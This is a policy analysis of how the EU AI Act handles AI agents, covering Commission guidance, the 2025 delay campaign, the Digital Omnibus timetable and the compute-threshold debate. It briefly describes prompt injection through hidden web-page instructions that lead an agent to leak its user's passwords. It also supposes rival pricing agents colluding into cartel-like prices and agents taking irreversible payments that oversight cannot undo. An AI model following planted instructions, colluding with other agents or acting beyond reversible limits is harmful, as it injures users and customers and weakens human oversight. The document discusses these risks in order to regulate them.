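In June 2025, Oueslati and Staes-Polet published *Ahead of the Curve*, TFS's first detailed analysis of agents under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues extended it in their 2026 paper, and Gardhouse and Oueslati presented the main findings to a wider audience in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026).

They accept that the Act applies to agents, but object that its drafters had more predictable software in mind, with a stable level of risk and a clear division of responsibility between the companies involved. An agent can use new tools and information after its release, and the model's provider can't foresee every product that someone will build around the model.

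For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which works for software whose tasks have a right answer. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider an agent that allocates housing assistance. It has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

The rules on human oversight have a similar problem. Article 14 relies on a person being able to stop a system safely, but an agent may already have placed an order or made a payment that nobody can reverse. This criticism is fair, but the rules may still be workable. A company could require human approval before any large payment, and technical standards could make such limits part of compliance.

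They also find gaps in the rules on who must prevent misuse. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them and hand over its user's passwords. Providers of models with systemic risk must deal with misuse, but companies that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties. Hidden instructions also don't closely match the attacks listed in the Act, such as tampering with training data.

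On privacy, the authors argue that the Act expects companies to check a fixed set of data before release, but agents keep collecting personal data as they work. On fairness, they note that the Act's fundamental rights assessment leaves out many private uses, including employment systems, and was designed to be done only occasionally. An agent whose decisions change with use would need continuous monitoring.

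Several of these criticisms concern the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for those rules to cover agents explicitly. Model providers' duties already apply, so the two want the AI Office to issue guidance on those duties now.

### Harm that arises between agents

One of their questions for the Office is what model providers should do about harm that arises only when agents interact. Suppose two online retailers use pricing agents built on models from different companies, and each retailer tells its agent to maximise profit. One agent raises a price, and the other follows instead of undercutting it. Over time, customers end up paying about what a cartel would charge. Neither agent has produced anything harmful by itself, and the log of either one would show only ordinary price changes.

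The Code partly addresses this. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code lists collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk that providers must consider, and that it requires them to test models in realistic setups with tools. A provider could run many copies of its model against one another and might discover a tendency to collude, but it would be much harder to test every combination with rival models inside products that other companies have designed.

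Even if a provider finds the problem, the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise when agents interact, or on whether this is the model provider's job. The retailers can change their agents' instructions but may not understand why the prices rose. In this example, national authorities would normally supervise the agents, while the AI Office would supervise the models. Cooperation between the authorities and the AI Office may be slow, as Yicai reported that only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026.

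Higher prices for one product would probably not be a systemic risk, and competition law might deal with them better. The gap is more serious where many agents trade securities or manage infrastructure, because a failure could spread before anyone worked out which company had to act.

### The Commission's answer

The European Commission holds that the existing provisions cover agents. In guidance that Gardhouse and colleagues quote, it says that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and will usually also count as an AI system. It has also called its thinking on agents preliminary and said it would consider strategies for their risks if necessary.

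The TFS authors had already accepted that the law applies. They wanted to know what companies must do to comply, and this answer does not explain how a provider should test for collusion or when it has done enough.

The Commission has been more specific about which agents count as high-risk. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines would make it harder for a company to sell an agent for every purpose while disclaiming responsibility for dangerous uses, but they do not settle who is responsible when several agents cause harm together.

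Gardhouse and Oueslati also asked what adequate protection against loss of control looks like for agents. The Commission could give the first official answer if it opens proceedings in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and explains what the companies should have done differently.

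## Pressure to delay or weaken the requirements

Companies asked the European Commission to postpone the rules for general-purpose models by two years, to August 2027. The Commission refused in 2025, which is why the AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

Companies and governments have also pressed for lighter duties and for a higher computation threshold, so that fewer models would count as posing systemic risk. Makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, got later deadlines and some lighter duties, but developers of general-purpose models got very little relief, at least in the text of the law.

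### The 2025 campaign to "stop the clock"

On 30 June 2025, before the Code of Practice was published, 33 European start-up founders and investors complained in a letter that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". On 3 July, 46 chief executives sent a second letter. They included the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, as Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, to give companies time to comply and the EU time to simplify the rules.

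The best argument for delay was about timing. Companies should have had about three months with the finished Code before the duties began, but they got 23 days. The standards for high-risk systems were also late, so makers of those systems had no agreed way to show they complied.

Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told MLex that pausing the rules for general-purpose models should be an option if the Code was late, but only until the compliance tools were ready. The US Mission to the EU asked the Commission to delete some of the Code's provisions, according to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*.

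The fullest reply came from Laura Caroli, a former adviser in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) pointed out that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which companies had been able to read for a year, and that the Code was only one way to meet them. The strictest duties would apply to a handful of companies, many of which had already published safety frameworks. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. Caroli and Uuk also argued that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared on time.

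Caroli and Uuk were right that the law was already clear about what it covered, but "ready" was an overstatement. Their article appeared a few hours before the Code, and the Commission's guidelines on which models fall under the rules came eight days later. The comparison with existing practice is also stronger for safety than for the rest of the Code. Caroli and Uuk thought companies had more to improve on transparency and copyright, and those duties also apply to smaller providers.

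The Commission had answered the chief executives within a day. On 4 July its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "there is no stop the clock, there is no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He said the Commission was legally obliged to keep to the dates. Five days later, 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act, according to EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025).

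The Commission may not have been able to agree. Only Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can change dates set in the Act, and they had four weeks to do so. The Commission could have promised not to act on breaches, but it had no power to fine model providers until August 2026 anyway.

In practice, companies got some of what they wanted from that first year. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) had asked for a grace period for the Code. Caroli and Uuk expected the AI Office to treat signatories as acting in good faith and give them time to implement the Code. The law firm King & Spalding similarly advised clients in *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) that signatories effectively had until August 2026 to bring new models into full compliance.

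### How the omnibus became law

The campaign for a delay continued after the summer but shifted mostly to high-risk systems. Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency, was still pushing for a pause in the autumn, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. At a round table in September, some member states called for the high-risk duties to be suspended because the standards were late. CDT, which reported on the meeting, called the debate a "vicious circle" because talk of a pause can itself lead member states to delay.

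On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the rules for high-risk systems. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called it "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Euronews, 2025). The trade association CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes. It asked for more realistic deadlines in its *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (CCIA Europe, 2026).

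In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the digital industry, wanted lawmakers to adopt the delay separately and then examine whether the Act worked at all. A month later, its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) put the cost of complying with all regulation across the EU economy at around €500 billion a year. Because the figure is so broad, it is poor evidence about the cost of the AI Act, and worse evidence about the cost of duties that only model providers have.

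Parliament and the Council kept the delay and the other changes in one package and reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Industry welcomed the new dates, according to ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market*. Parliament adopted the agreed text without other amendments on 16 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

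The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the omnibus is formally known, changed the timetable as follows:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Compliance of models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
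| High-risk systems classed by use, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for the first group of high-risk systems and 12 months for the second. Its effects will last longer, because a system already on the market when the requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in mid-2027, for example, could keep selling the same version after December 2027 without complying. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

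Lawmakers shortened the delay the Commission had proposed for marking AI-generated content. The Commission would have given older systems until 2 February 2027, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, but the final deadline is two months earlier.

Treating models and high-risk systems differently makes sense if the test is whether companies had usable guidance. By November 2025 model providers had the Code, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The regulation's preamble cites the missing standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The second reason is awkward because it rewards governments for being late with a task the Act gave them.

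### Requests to lighten the duties

The omnibus cut some duties outside the rules for models. Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Providers have less information to register when they judge that a system in a listed category is not high-risk. The Commission will write the requirements for AI in machinery into the separate machinery law. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

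CCIA had complained that the Act's copyright provisions for model providers reach beyond the EU, which it said conflicted with international principles. The omnibus does not change these provisions. It leaves Articles 51 to 55 and Article 101, on fines, as they were.

Under the omnibus, medium-sized companies face different maximum fines depending on which rules they break. Suppose a company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million breaks a rule for high-risk systems. Its maximum fine is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so €3 million. If it breaks a rule for general-purpose models, the maximum is still the higher of the two, €15 million.

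A few changes elsewhere in the Act do affect model developers. Developers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. When the duties for high-risk systems start, a company that supplies a model for such a system will have to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access it will provide. The omnibus adds a fine for failing to do so.

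The omnibus also changes the legal status of the Code. King & Spalding had told clients in 2025 that signatories would have a rebuttable presumption of conformity, and TFS's staff took a similar view in their paper on agents. But the preamble to the omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant such a presumption. A preamble doesn't bind courts in the way an article does, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers meant. The Commission can also no longer approve a code through an implementing act, and now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Companies can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, though the legal benefit of signing is smaller than some of them had probably hoped.

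### The dispute over the computation threshold

A higher threshold would apply the same safety duties to fewer companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. CCIA called the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP outdated and complained that the omnibus proposal did not raise it.

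One higher threshold circulating among industry lobbyists was 10^26. A developer using 15 trillion training tokens reaches the present threshold with a model of about 110 billion parameters. At 10^26, the model could have about 1.1 trillion parameters before the presumption of systemic risk applied. Providers of models between the two thresholds would no longer have to test for systemic risk or report serious incidents, unless the Commission designated their models individually.

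The demand also came from outside industry. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety rules, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. If the AI Office's small safety unit has to supervise dozens of models, it will have less time for the few most capable ones, where enforcement matters most, so a higher threshold could help.

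The case against a tenfold increase in the threshold is that it could release models from the safety duties just as they become capable enough to need them. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation, so a new model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP may well be more dangerous than an older one trained with the same amount. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as they improve. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after a competitor releases a better one.

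Some critics doubted that any computation threshold would work for long. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, argued that training computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Bitkom wanted regular reviews of the threshold and, in the long term, an approach based on capabilities. That approach would be closer to the law's purpose, but a developer can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test.

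The Commission can change the threshold without the omnibus, through a delegated act that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. By April 2026 it had not committed to an update, and no sign of one has appeared since. The usual objection period is three months, so a decision in December 2026 would probably not take effect until March 2027.

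### TFS and Iliadis on delay

No statement has been found from TFS or Iliadis on the pause campaign or the omnibus. It is also unclear whether TFS signed the July 2025 letter against delay or Amnesty International's later civil society letter, *Safeguard the AI Act*. Caroli and Uuk did not write their article for TFS, so it can't be taken as TFS's position.

The texts that TFS's people did sign suggest support for strict rules, but they dealt with questions other than delay. Oueslati's article with Nemitz, published on the same day as the start-ups' letter, was about companies' influence on the wording of the Code. TFS's open letter of autumn 2026 called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, but by then the omnibus had settled the dates. An organisation with that record is unlikely to have favoured a two-year pause for frontier models. Still, TFS could have opposed that pause and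 accepted a delay for high-risk systems, as some supporters of the Act did.

In their 2023 blueprint, Moës and Ryan recommended that regulators keep updating their measure of computation. They wrote it before the Act had a threshold, so it is not evidence that they would support a threshold of 10^26.

### Demands since the omnibus

The omnibus has not ended the argument about high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called its changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that Brussels had only gained time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later start date does not change those requirements. Companies will soon have another chance to argue this, because the Commission must decide by August 2027 where product safety laws already give enough protection to replace parts of the Act.

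The next deadline for general-purpose models is 2 August 2027, by which older models must comply. The omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have had to propose a further delay by late November 2026 for it to take effect in time, and no such proposal has been found.
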